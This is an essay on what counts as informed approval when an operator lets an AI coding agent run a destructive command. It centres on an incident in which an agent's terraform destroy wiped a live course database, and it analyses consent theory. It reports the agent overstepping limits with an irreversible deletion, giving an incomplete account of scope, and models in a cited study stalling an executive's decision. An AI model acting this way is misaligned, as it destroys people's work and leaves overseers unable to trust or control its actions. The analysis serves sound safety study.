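# Overruling an AI agent's advice and what counts as informed approval of a destructive action

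## How a person comes to approve a destructive action

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or change what a company rents from a cloud provider. The person who runs the agent, called the operator, can usually approve or stop its actions. This power matters most before a destructive action, which deletes or overwrites something and is hard or impossible to undo.

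An operator can approve a destructive action after misreading the command or without looking up its effects, and that approval looks the same afterwards as an informed one. Approval is informed when the operator understands the action's scope well enough to be deciding about that action. The scope is which things the action will affect, how many, and whether anyone can restore them. Informed approval is harder to recognize when the operator has gone against the agent's recommendation (an override). The operator has then at least heard an objection, but it may have had nothing to do with what gets deleted later.

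*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool uses by Anthropic customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions, and privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, so a coding agent is a fair example to examine.

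### How a command reaches the operator

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as a model that reasons and a surrounding program, the harness, that supplies the tools. If an operator asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, the model runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next step, and one request can lead to dozens of actions that the operator did not choose.

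The model cannot carry out a step by itself. It writes a tool call, which asks the harness to do something specific, such as run a given line in the terminal. Anthropic has the harness check each call before running it, partly by applying a set of rules. Deny rules block a call, ask rules make the harness ask the operator, and allow rules let the call through. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a deny rule on every Amazon cloud command overrides an allow rule for one harmless Amazon cloud command.

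If no rule decides, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In the mode Anthropic calls Manual, the harness stops before most commands and shows a permission prompt, the message in which an agent asks the operator to approve one action before it runs. The documentation's example has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a choice between yes, no, and two broader approvals. That is about all a person needs to judge `npm test`. The prompt for a command that deletes whatever another file lists would be just as short, but the operator would also need to know what was in that file to judge the command.

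The harness enforces rules and modes, but generally not instructions given in conversation. If an operator types "leave production alone" (production is the live system that users depend on), this influences what the model tries to do but, as Anthropic explains, does not change what Claude Code allows.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has much the same structure. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Some connected tools label certain actions as destructive, and Codex always asks before taking those actions. It also has a setting for never asking about anything.

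### What counts as saying yes

Most people would picture approval as a click on a permission prompt. The click covers one action, which the operator has had the chance to read. But operators may not read much before clicking, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A standing rule covers actions that nobody has written yet. If the operator answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a terminal command, Anthropic's harness saves an allow rule that holds in later sessions on the same project. The rule's scope depends on where its wildcard falls. The rule `git log *` lets the agent look through a project's history, while `git *` lets it run every command of the version-control program Git, including those that discard work. However, the harness offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the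 rule would allow, and a general rule for the file-search command `find` does not cover a `find` command that deletes what it finds.

Operators can also approve a plan. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the operator accepts it. When operators accept a plan, they also choose how closely to supervise its execution. One option requires separate approval for each edit, and another uses an automatic check instead. Approval of a plan to "clean up duplicate resources" could then cover commands that the plan never listed. Operators can also accept a plan by accident. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that Shift+Tab, which elsewhere switches between modes, approves the plan at this prompt.

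An operator who chooses a mode approves many actions in advance. The "accept edits" mode also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking, which its name doesn't suggest. The broadest mode is bypass mode, which the operator can switch on with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and which removes nearly all prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the flag unsafe in most situations. The company recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage, but its own figures show that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

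With the prompts off, the operator can still interrupt. The agent's description of what it is about to do scrolls past, and the operator approves the action by not pressing Esc to cancel it. People work this way more often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every step.

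An operator who doesn't object to an announced action may have judged it safe or may have been looking at another window, and you can't tell which from their silence.

Since August 2026 Anthropic has been making auto mode the default. In this mode a second model reviews actions instead of the operator. Anthropic lists `terraform destroy`, the command at the centre of the case below, among the actions that auto mode blocks unless the operator has specifically allowed them. In February 2026 the default was still to ask a person each time, but the operator in this case had switched that off.

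### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses in data and machine-learning engineering have drawn more than 100,000 people. An AI agent deleted the live system behind those courses. Grigorev described the deletion within two weeks in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and again in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Both accounts are his, but they differ on one important point.

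The tool was Terraform, a HashiCorp program that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that a state file records which real server, database or network each configuration entry stands for, and that by default Terraform keeps this file in the folder where someone runs it.

In February 2026 Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which already hosted the DataTalks.Club course platform. He wanted to add the new site to the course platform's existing Terraform setup. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but Grigorev overruled it because sharing the existing private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

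Grigorev began deploying at about 10 p.m. on Thursday 26 February. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, though he had assumed it was in online storage. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as nonexistent and began building everything again. The agent reported about a hundred resources to create, where Grigorev expected five or six. He told Rootly that he was running in skip-permissions mode, so the agent was already creating them as he read the number. He stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates.

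Grigorev then told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify which resources were new and to delete only those. In the interview, he adds that he explicitly told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them.

Meanwhile he archived the Terraform folder, including its state file, on the old computer and moved the archive to the new one. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old. He thought the deletion had finished, but he had not checked. He also did not notice the agent unpack the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The state file in the working folder now listed the live course platform.

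The agent then gave up on deleting resources through the AWS tool and proposed `terraform destroy`. It argued that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run, still believing that it covered only the duplicates. But according to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, it removes all the objects that a Terraform configuration manages. At about 11 p.m. it deleted the course platform's database, private network, server cluster and load balancers, along with the gateway machine that gave access to them.

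Grigorev found out about the deletion when the platform stopped loading. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. He was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But he had not known that deleting the database would also delete its automatic snapshots, and they were gone. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that his console did not show. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

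Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributed the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) blamed improper supervision. The setup mistake explains only part of what happened. The missing state file led to unwanted duplicates, and if it had stayed missing, `terraform destroy` should have deleted those and little else. The command became dangerous to the course platform when the old state file was restored.

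### Two decisions, in opposite directions

Grigorev rejected the agent's early advice to keep the projects separate, and later accepted its proposal to destroy. Ignoring the warning therefore does not fully explain the outcome.

The agent's early advice to give the new site its own Terraform project was good. The site would have correctly started with an empty state file, and there would have been no duplicates to clean up. Grigorev counts not listening as one of his mistakes and has since split the projects. But the advice was about sharing infrastructure, and he doesn't mention deletion in his account of it. He overruled it before he knew the state file was missing. He accepted a messier setup in which one error could spread further, but he learned nothing from the exchange about what a later command would delete.

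On the second occasion he agreed with the agent, which argued for using Terraform because Terraform had created the duplicates. Terraform had also created production, so the argument applied equally to both, and he could not have learned from it which of them was about to be destroyed.

Within the previous hour or so, in the same session and with prompts off, Grigorev had caught the faulty deployment because he saw a long list where he expected a short one. Neither of his accounts mentions a list or a count before the destroy. HashiCorp's command `terraform plan -destroy` prints such a list without deleting anything. Terraform also has its own confirmation step. A guide on Mintlify reproduces the prompt, which warns that there is no undo and requires a typed "yes" to destroy all resources. The option `-auto-approve` skips this step, and Grigorev's timeline describes the fatal command as an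 auto-approve one, so it seems he got no confirmation prompt from either the harness or Terraform.

He teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run destroy if he had been working by hand, because he knows exactly what that does. He had the expertise but was missing one fact about one file and, as it turned out, another about backups.

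The two accounts describe the approval differently. In the first, the agent announces that it will run `terraform destroy` and Grigorev does not stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests this as a question, and he recalls thinking that it made sense. Neither account makes clear whether he ever typed a yes. Rootly's summary nonetheless refers to the command as one he approved, and Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault.

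Taking the blame for a deletion is different from having agreed to it, though. If approval covers whatever the command does, Grigorev approved the removal of everything in the state file, because `terraform destroy` removes all of it. If approval covers only what he had in mind, he approved the removal of some duplicates and nobody approved the rest. He says he had also told the agent to leave production alone, and he doesn't take that instruction back in either account.

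## What an informed approval requires

Whether Grigorev agreed to lose his course platform depends on what counts as agreement. Most of the careful work on that question comes from medical ethics. Doctors and researchers need consent from people who often don't follow the details, so philosophers have had to work out how much a person must understand for their consent to be valid. A simplified example shows where they disagree. An agent offers to "remove the duplicates", the operator says yes, and the agent's command deletes the production database.

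### Consent as authorization

The usual account breaks informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, report wide agreement on this list but object to using it as a definition. They think it reflects the concerns of medicine and malpractice law, which give great weight to what the professional told the patient. A physician undergoing an operation could give well-informed consent without any disclosure, because she already understands the procedure.

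By Faden and Beauchamp's own definition, a person gives informed consent when they intentionally authorize a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Authorizing is more than going along. They compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without resisting, but without giving permission either. Someone who authorizes an act uses whatever right or power they have to give another person the right to act, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. They must also understand that they are doing this. They don't need to have proposed the act themselves, so an operator can authorize a deletion that the agent suggested.

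In the duplicates example, nobody is forcing the operator, who means to authorize something, but there is a problem with the operator's understanding. Substantial understanding allows for some error, so a patient who is wrong about a rare side effect may still understand enough. But it is hard to see how an operator could substantially understand a deletion while being wrong about which database will be deleted.

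The Encyclopedia.com entry *Informed Consent* gives a longer list of elements, taken from Beauchamp and Childress. The list separates disclosing information from recommending a plan, and requires understanding of both. An operator can know exactly what the agent recommends and still not know what the command will affect.

Faden and Beauchamp describe a second meaning of informed consent, which they call effective consent. Consent is effective if it satisfies the rules of the institution that asks for it, whatever the person understood. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks carefully and agrees to give her twin sister a kidney, but her state doesn't let people consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent isn't effective. A patient who signs a form without understanding it can give effective consent without authorizing the treatment.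 Faden and Beauchamp note that some health professionals talk of "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature.

A permission prompt collects effective consent, meaning consent that satisfies the system's rules. If the operator answers yes to "remove the duplicates", the harness allows the command even if the operator has misunderstood it. Better rules could bring effective consent closer to real authorization. Hospitals and regulators have tried requiring waiting periods, witnesses and evidence of comprehension.

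### Agreeing to a description

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act "under a certain description". Onora O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* points out that consent is a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping, so its object is a statement about the act. Such attitudes don't automatically extend to what the statement implies. If A implies B and I don't see that it does, I can consent to A without consenting to B. Likewise, if I consent to something without knowing that it causes harm, I haven't consented to the harm, even if the link is well known.

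O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, an English hospital where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right.

The DataTalks.Club deletion has the same structure if Grigorev approved the command as written. The state file listed the course platform's database by then, so "run `terraform destroy`" and "delete the course platform's database" both described what happened, but he could accept the first description without accepting the second. The loss of the automatic snapshots was an unforeseen effect of the kind O'Neill describes.

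An operator who approves "remove the duplicates" has a simpler complaint, because the description itself was bad. It is false if the command deletes only production. If the command deletes both the duplicates and production, the description is true but leaves out the deletion that matters most. O'Neill's earlier article, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), holds that consent to a description that misdescribes the act, or is "economical with the truth", may be misdirected and so won't justify the act. O'Neill is also wary of treating silence as consent, because people would then be consenting to everything they didn't actively reject, including things they hadn't noticed.

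This argument could imply that no consent is ever informed, since any act has endless true descriptions and nobody can consider them all. O'Neill accepts that limit and doesn't ask for ever more specific consent. She argues that forms with many detailed propositions may reassure administrators who fear lawsuits, but backfire once people treat them as boxes to tick. She thinks consent is meant to ensure that nobody is deceiving or coercing the person. A limited amount of accurate information can do that if the person can easily get more and easily withdraw their consent later.

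A prompt could let the operator choose how much to read by giving a short, accurate summary with the full list one keystroke away. But the operator can't withdraw approval once a deletion has run. O'Neill concedes that some medical consent has the same limit, since a surgeon can't put her appendix back. The operator's protection therefore has to come from what they could find out before approving.

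### What a yes covers

Nobody could safely rely on an approval that covered only what the approver had privately pictured. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks what determines which actions a person permits by consenting. Dougherty calls this range of actions the scope of the consent, but "coverage" is a safer word here because "scope" is easy to confuse with the scope of a command.

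Three accounts of coverage compete, as Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, sets them out. On the mental account, consent covers what the person intends to permit. On the communication account, it covers what the other party correctly takes the person to be permitting. Dougherty rejects both for an evidential account, whose central rule is the Due Diligence Principle. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes it in full. In outline, a consent covers an action at a given time if:

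- the person has given consent and has not withdrawn it;
- the reliable evidence available at that time sufficiently supports the interpretation that they mean their consent to apply to this action;
- the evidence would still support that interpretation after the other party had done all the checking they had a duty to do.

On all three accounts, the approval in the duplicates example doesn't cover the production database. The operator intended to permit only the removal of duplicates, communicated nothing more, and gave no evidence of wanting anything else.

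The accounts reach different conclusions if the approval is worded differently. Suppose the operator approves "destroy everything in the current state file" while wrongly believing the file lists only duplicates. Woodard illustrates Dougherty's approach with a host who tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!", thinking the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The invitation still covers the Labrador, even if the host privately meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of the words outweighs a private intention. By that reasoning, approval to destroy "everything" could cover production.

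But for Dougherty, the evidence required also depends on the stakes. A mistake about a live database can destroy years of work, which is far worse than getting a dog's breed wrong, so an agent would have to check more before relying on the word "everything". If it had been told to leave production alone and then found production in the state file, the evidence would no longer support reading "everything" broadly.

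Ichikawa objects that Dougherty merges two questions, whether someone consented and whether the other party should have made sure. He imagines a neighbour asking to use his back yard to meet a few friends. Ichikawa nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. He thinks that he has consented and that the neighbour should still check. On Dougherty's principle, the consent doesn't cover the gathering until the neighbour has better evidence. Ichikawa rightly finds it strange that the neighbour's checking would create the permission when Ichikawa himself had done nothing further.

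For deletions, the disagreement mostly affects how people may describe what happened. Suppose an operator types "clean up the old stuff" and means to include an old test database, but the agent has no good way to know this and deletes it without asking. Ichikawa and Dougherty agree that the agent should have asked, but Ichikawa could call the deletion approved but reckless, while Dougherty would have to call it unapproved.

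Woodard's objection is more practical. Applying the principle means weighing conventions, past exchanges, personality, stakes and the effort of investigating, and the two parties will often weigh these differently, so the principle gives little guidance to people who need to know whether they may proceed. For destructive actions, that is a good reason to decide in advance which facts an operator must know.

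### How little understanding could be enough

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that most accounts of consent require people to understand too much. In their view, consent is valid when it successfully waives a right, and this requires a person to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The person does not have to understand the risks or the purpose.

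On their account, consent redraws a boundary between two parties, so the person giving it needs to understand only which act it will make permissible. If a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood and he thinks she wants to sketch it, he hasn't permitted her to use a needle. If he knows that she will put a needle in his arm and take some blood, his consent is valid even if he has never thought about bruising.

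Millum and Bromwich test this on a harder case. Vincent agrees to let Dr. Al-Bishi insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines an ordinary hypodermic, but the biopsy needs a much wider "gun needle", which he would have refused. The consent form describes the needle accurately, and he could have looked at it beforehand. Millum and Bromwich think whether Vincent consented depends on what he and Al-Bishi communicated. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to the gun needle, however much it shocks him. If he took the word to mean a hypodermic and she meant a gun needle, they failed to communicate and he consented to nothing.

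The duplicates example fails even this undemanding test. The operator thought the proposal was about duplicates, but the command did something else, so the operator and the agent never shared an understanding of the act. Grigorev's case is harder. If he and the agent both understood the proposal as "destroy whatever Terraform manages here", he is like the Vincent who agreed to any medical needle, and his approval was valid. It wasn't valid if he understood the proposal as "destroy the duplicates, using Terraform". His belief that only the duplicates would go favours the second reading, but his knowledge of Terraform keeps the first possible.

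Millum and Bromwich argue that a person can give valid consent without understanding the risks. Suppose a trial drug has a risk that no scientist has discovered. The researcher doesn't mention it, but a participant's consent is still valid. If the researcher knows about the risk and hides it, the consent is invalid, even though the participant understands exactly as much as before. So the consent is invalid because the researcher has controlled his decision by controlling what he learned, not because he was ignorant of the risk.

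Disclosure therefore has a purpose of its own. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich derive from that purpose a rule that the person who asks must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The minimal view thus requires little of the person who approves, but it is fairly strict about what the person asking must disclose.

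This rule applies fairly strongly to agents. The agent in Grigorev's session had unpacked the archive that restored the old state file, and any operator would want and expect to be told that a destroy command was now targeting a file that listed production resources. But an agent may replace a file without reading it. Millum and Bromwich hold that a researcher who is negligently ignorant of a risk discloses poorly but doesn't exercise illegitimate control, because she can't withhold what she doesn't know. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that never opened the state file.

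Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* argues that someone who asks for consent can have a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide. If the asker breaches this duty, and the other person says yes because of the breach, the asker can't use that yes to justify the action. The duty covers facts the asker could reasonably be expected to know. Terraform can list what a destroy command would delete, so it is reasonable to expect an agent to find out before asking for approval.

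Dougherty also holds that if the asker has disclosed the facts and the other person chooses not to take them in, the resulting ignorance doesn't invalidate the consent. Dougherty compares this to ticking a box to say that you have read the terms and conditions, but limits the rule to certain facts and adds that we take responsibility for unread terms when they are of reasonable length. So an operator who dismisses a short, accurate list of what will be deleted has little ground for complaint afterwards, unlike one whose prompt showed only "remove the duplicates".

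### A standard for destructive actions

These theories support a short list of facts that an operator should know before approving a destructive action.

The operator should know which things the action will delete. All the theories require this in some form, because an operator who doesn't know this is approving a different act.

**How much** the action will delete needs separate attention, because a person can be right about the kind of thing being deleted and badly wrong about the amount. The parents at Alder Hey knew that the hospital would take tissue, but not how much. Grigorev had noticed the faulty deployment earlier that evening from the length of a list.

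**Whether anyone can undo the action** matters because O'Neill's remedy for incomplete information is the chance to withdraw consent, and that chance doesn't exist after a permanent deletion. An operator who wrongly believes there is a backup thinks they still have it.

The operator also needs to know **whether the facts are current**, because the description they approve can stop being true before the command runs. Dougherty's principle ties coverage to the evidence at a particular time for a similar reason. Grigorev's understanding of the state file went out of date this way during the cleanup.

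Evidence that the operator knows these things can be stronger or weaker. Understanding is *assumed* if the only evidence is the approval and perhaps the operator's experience. It is *stated* if the operator has put their belief into words. It is *tested* if a person or program has compared that belief with the facts and found that they match.

| What the operator should know | Assumed | Stated | Tested |
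|---|---|---|---|
| Which things | The operator approves a command that names no resources | The operator writes "only the duplicates" | The resources the operator names match the list of what the command will delete |
| How much | The operator has run similar commands before | The operator expects about a hundred deletions | The number matches a count made from that list |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The operator probably knows how the backups work | The operator says that last night's backup will survive | Someone confirms that the deletion will leave that backup intact |
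| Whether the facts are current | Nobody has mentioned a change | The operator says that the list is from this evening | Someone makes the list again just before the command runs and finds no difference |

An operator's understanding is verified only if it has been tested, so that there is evidence beyond the approval itself that the operator has the facts right. An untested statement of what the operator believes is still useful, particularly if it is wrong. If Grigorev had said that the state file held only duplicates, or that the nightly backup would survive, a single lookup could have exposed the mistake. Instead, his understanding was assumed on every point, and his expertise made that assumption seem reasonable.

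How much evidence to demand should depend on the stakes, as it does for Dougherty. Assuming that the user understands is good enough for temporary files that a program can regenerate, but not for the only copy of other people's work.

Millum and Bromwich would accept the first item as something the operator must understand, and also the amount when it is part of what the operator is permitting. They would say the agent should disclose the other two, that the deletion is permanent and when the agent made the list, but that the approval would be valid even if the operator didn't understand them.

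Millum and Bromwich would object even more to making tested understanding a condition of valid approval. In one study they cite, of American cancer patients enrolled in clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had been proven best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% failed to recognize that taking part carried extra risks compared with standard treatment. If valid consent required people to understand all this, a lot of medical research would be going ahead without valid consent. Experts seem reluctant to accept that conclusion. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on what participants in biobank research must understand, then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood all of it, even after review and retesting. On several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand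 them.

This is a strong argument about validity. An operator who reads "this cannot be undone", pays no attention and clicks yes has probably permitted the deletion. The four-part standard is better understood as a rule for effective consent, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. An institution can reasonably set such a rule above the minimum for validity, because it also wants to catch mistakes. The consequences of a strict standard also differ. A patient who fails a comprehension test might lose access to a treatment, whereas most deletions can wait a few minutes, and irreversible actions are rare according to Anthropic's figures. O'Neill's warning about ticking boxes still applies, because operators who had to confirm four facts for every harmless command would soon confirm them without looking.

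### The legal tests of meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines issued in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. They wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

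Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is about human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it runs;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation in place of checking for oneself;
- interpret the output correctly;
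- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system or stop it.

Article 14 mostly covers what an overseer must be able to do. It doesn't generally require evidence that the overseer understood a particular output before acting on it. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

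The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

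Neither article would normally govern an operator who lets a coding agent delete cloud resources. Article 22 is about decisions that affect individuals, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. The GDPR guidelines are still a useful comparison. Grigorev had the authority to stop the command and more than enough competence to judge it, but he lacked the relevant data. He would have passed a test based only on the reviewer's position and qualifications.

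### Permission and blame

According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person who authorizes an act both gives another party the right to do it and accepts some or all of the responsibility for its consequences. The other party must, however, carry it out responsibly and without negligence. If an operator approves the deletion of twelve listed duplicates and the agent carelessly deletes a thirteenth resource, the operator authorized only the twelve deletions and isn't responsible for the agent's carelessness.

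Responsibility can also shift to people who gave no real permission. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which human operators take the blame for failures that were not entirely in their control. She studied the responses to several accidents involving automated systems and found that accountability shifted from the automation and the people controlling it at a distance to the nearest operators, who had limited knowledge, capacity or control. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, explains the term in its description of a talk by Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

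If a permission prompt shows only the words `terraform destroy` and a yes button, the log will record that the operator approved the command. The company that made the agent can point to that record, and the operator will probably be blamed for the deletion, although nobody established that the operator knew what the state file listed. A click made without that knowledge does very little to authorize the deletion.

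Grigorev's case is an imperfect example because several of his own choices contributed to the deletion and he had reason to accept blame for them.

The theories of consent also assume that whoever asks for permission can owe duties to the person who gives it. An AI agent probably can't, so the duties of disclosure would fall on the company that builds it and on anyone who configures it for others. Dougherty borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian gets hurt taking a shortcut through the site. Whether the pedestrian's choice relieves the officials of responsibility depends on whether they had good reason to dig, limited the danger and publicized it. A company whose agent can run destructive commands has similar questions to answer before it relies on an operator's click.

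The students whose homework was in the database had not approved anything. An operator can delegate only the authority they have, so Grigorev would still have been answerable to the students even if the approval had been fully informed.

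## What overruling an agent's advice shows about understanding

Overruling an agent's advice is weak evidence that the operator understands what a later command will delete. It is fairly strong evidence if the agent warned of that same deletion, the warning was still accurate when the command ran, and the operator understood it. Otherwise, the override may reveal nothing about whether the operator understands the deletion, and it can even be a sign that they have misunderstood.

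People can know very different things about an agent's objection. Suppose an agent advises against emptying a storage folder because it holds the only copies of last year's invoices. An operator who skims the message knows that the agent objects, while one who reads it properly also knows why. Neither yet knows the scope of the command the agent will run, which may cover other folders too. Someone else might know the exact scope without reading the objection, because she put the invoices there herself.

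### Four ways to overrule the same agent

The invoice folder can illustrate all four cases. In each, the agent objects to emptying the folder, the operator answers "go ahead anyway", and the agent runs a command that deletes the only copies of the invoices.

Suppose the agent had warned of this loss. An operator who read the warning had been told what would be lost and that nobody could recover it, which is most of what informed approval requires. But "go ahead anyway" is ambiguous. The operator may accept losing the invoices, or may not believe the agent, perhaps because they think the accounting system keeps its own copies. An operator who doesn't believe the warning doesn't expect a loss, so they haven't accepted it. If the agent was right, that operator's override is evidence that they misunderstood the facts.

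People can disagree with a warning without accepting the risk. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports 33 responses in which participants disagreed with an AI system's warning that a conversation was a scam. In two-thirds of these the participant still did something safe, and in about a fifth they carried on with the conversation. The numbers are small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

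A reason makes it much easier to tell which one the operator meant. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) collects developers' replies to AI agents that had reviewed their code. When one agent complained about the grammar of a message, the developer called this a false positive and pointed out that the message already used the singular. Anyone can check that reply against the code. If the operator in the invoice example had written "the accounting system has copies", the agent could have checked that too and might have found the mistake before the deletion.

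Suppose the agent had objected only that emptying the folder would slow the company's website during working hours. The operator knows traffic is low today and overrules the agent for that good reason. They have thought carefully about one risk, but nobody has mentioned invoices. Grigorev's override was a similar case, since the agent's early advice was about sharing infrastructure between projects. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on authorization, gives the general rule that nobody can presume that consent in one domain transfers to another.

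Agents sometimes object to an action for reasons unrelated to its effects. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six AI models each hold ten-round conversations with a simulated executive about removing a senior employee. The executive then changed the decision and asked for a message carrying out the new one. In 49 of 270 runs, the model withheld the message without refusing outright, usually by asking the executive to explain or reconsider. In 44 of those 49, it cited the executive's earlier statements or commitments. It may be fair to point out that someone has changed their mind, but a person who overrules that objection has learned nothing from it about what the action will do.

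The third case is easier to miss because the folder's contents change after the warning. On Monday the agent warns that the folder holds forty old reports, and the operator accepts losing them because nobody needs them. On Wednesday a colleague moves the invoices into the folder, and on Thursday the agent empties it. The operator understood only what would have been lost on Monday. An investigator who later reads the log will find a specific warning, a considered answer and a matching folder name, and could easily conclude that the operator knew what they were doing.

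Finally, suppose the warning was accurate, up to date and about the invoices, but the operator dismissed it out of habit, as they had the previous thirty. The log would look the same if the operator had read the warning and accepted the loss. An answer within a second or a history of never taking the agent's advice might suggest habit, but neither is conclusive. For example, an operator who knows the folder well can also answer in a second.

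### How far an override should move the estimate

Overruling an agent's general objection can be only weak evidence that an operator understands a deletion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 operators are about to approve a deletion, and half of them understand its scope. All of them have earlier heard the agent object to the project in general terms. If 60% of those who understand the scope would overrule such an objection, and 50% of those who don't, then 60 operators overrule the agent with an understanding of the deletion and 50 do so without one. An override therefore raises the chance that the operator understands from 50% to 60 in 110, or about 55%.

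Suppose instead that someone asks the operators what the command will delete. If 90% of those who understand answer correctly and 10% of the others guess correctly, 90 correct answers will come from people who understand and 10 from people who don't. A correct answer therefore raises the probability that an operator understands from 50% to 90%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, explains the difference:

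*odds after = odds before × (share of those who understand who would do this ÷ share of those who don't who would do this)*

The ratio in brackets is 1.2 for the override and 9 for the correct answer. If the two are independent, an operator who overrules the agent and also answers correctly has a ratio of 10.8 and a probability of understanding of about 92%, so the override adds very little to the correct answer. If operators overrule every objection from habit, whether they understand or not, the ratio for the override is 1 and it provides no evidence of understanding.

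In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked people to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. Participants who saw a conventional approval prompt scored 57.1% on comprehension.

The result is less intuitive when the agent warns of the exact loss. Say the warning makes 60 of the 100 operators who hadn't understood do so, so that 160 of the 200 now understand. Most people don't want to lose their invoices, so only 20% of those 160 go ahead, compared with 50% of the 40 who still don't understand. Of the 52 operators who go ahead, 32 understand, or about 62%. That is higher than the 50% of all operators who understood before the warning, but lower than the 80% who understood after it, before anyone had answered.

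In this version the warning improved the operators' understanding, and the override is a reason to suspect that it failed with this operator. An override will raise the same suspicion whenever understanding a deletion makes people less willing to approve it, which should be true of most deletions that people later regret.

The effect reverses if the files are worthless. Operators who understand the scope are then the most willing to continue, so an override is evidence that the operator understood it. An observer who doesn't know whether the files matter may not know whether an override makes understanding more or less likely.

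### The case for taking an operator at their word

There is a serious argument for treating an override as informed. The agent disclosed the risk, and the operator had a chance to think about it and deliberately made a choice that was theirs to make. On Dougherty's account of consent, someone who declines to take in properly disclosed facts can't usually complain afterwards. Asking the operator again would be paternalistic, because it treats a competent adult's decision as a mistake until they have justified it to the agent.

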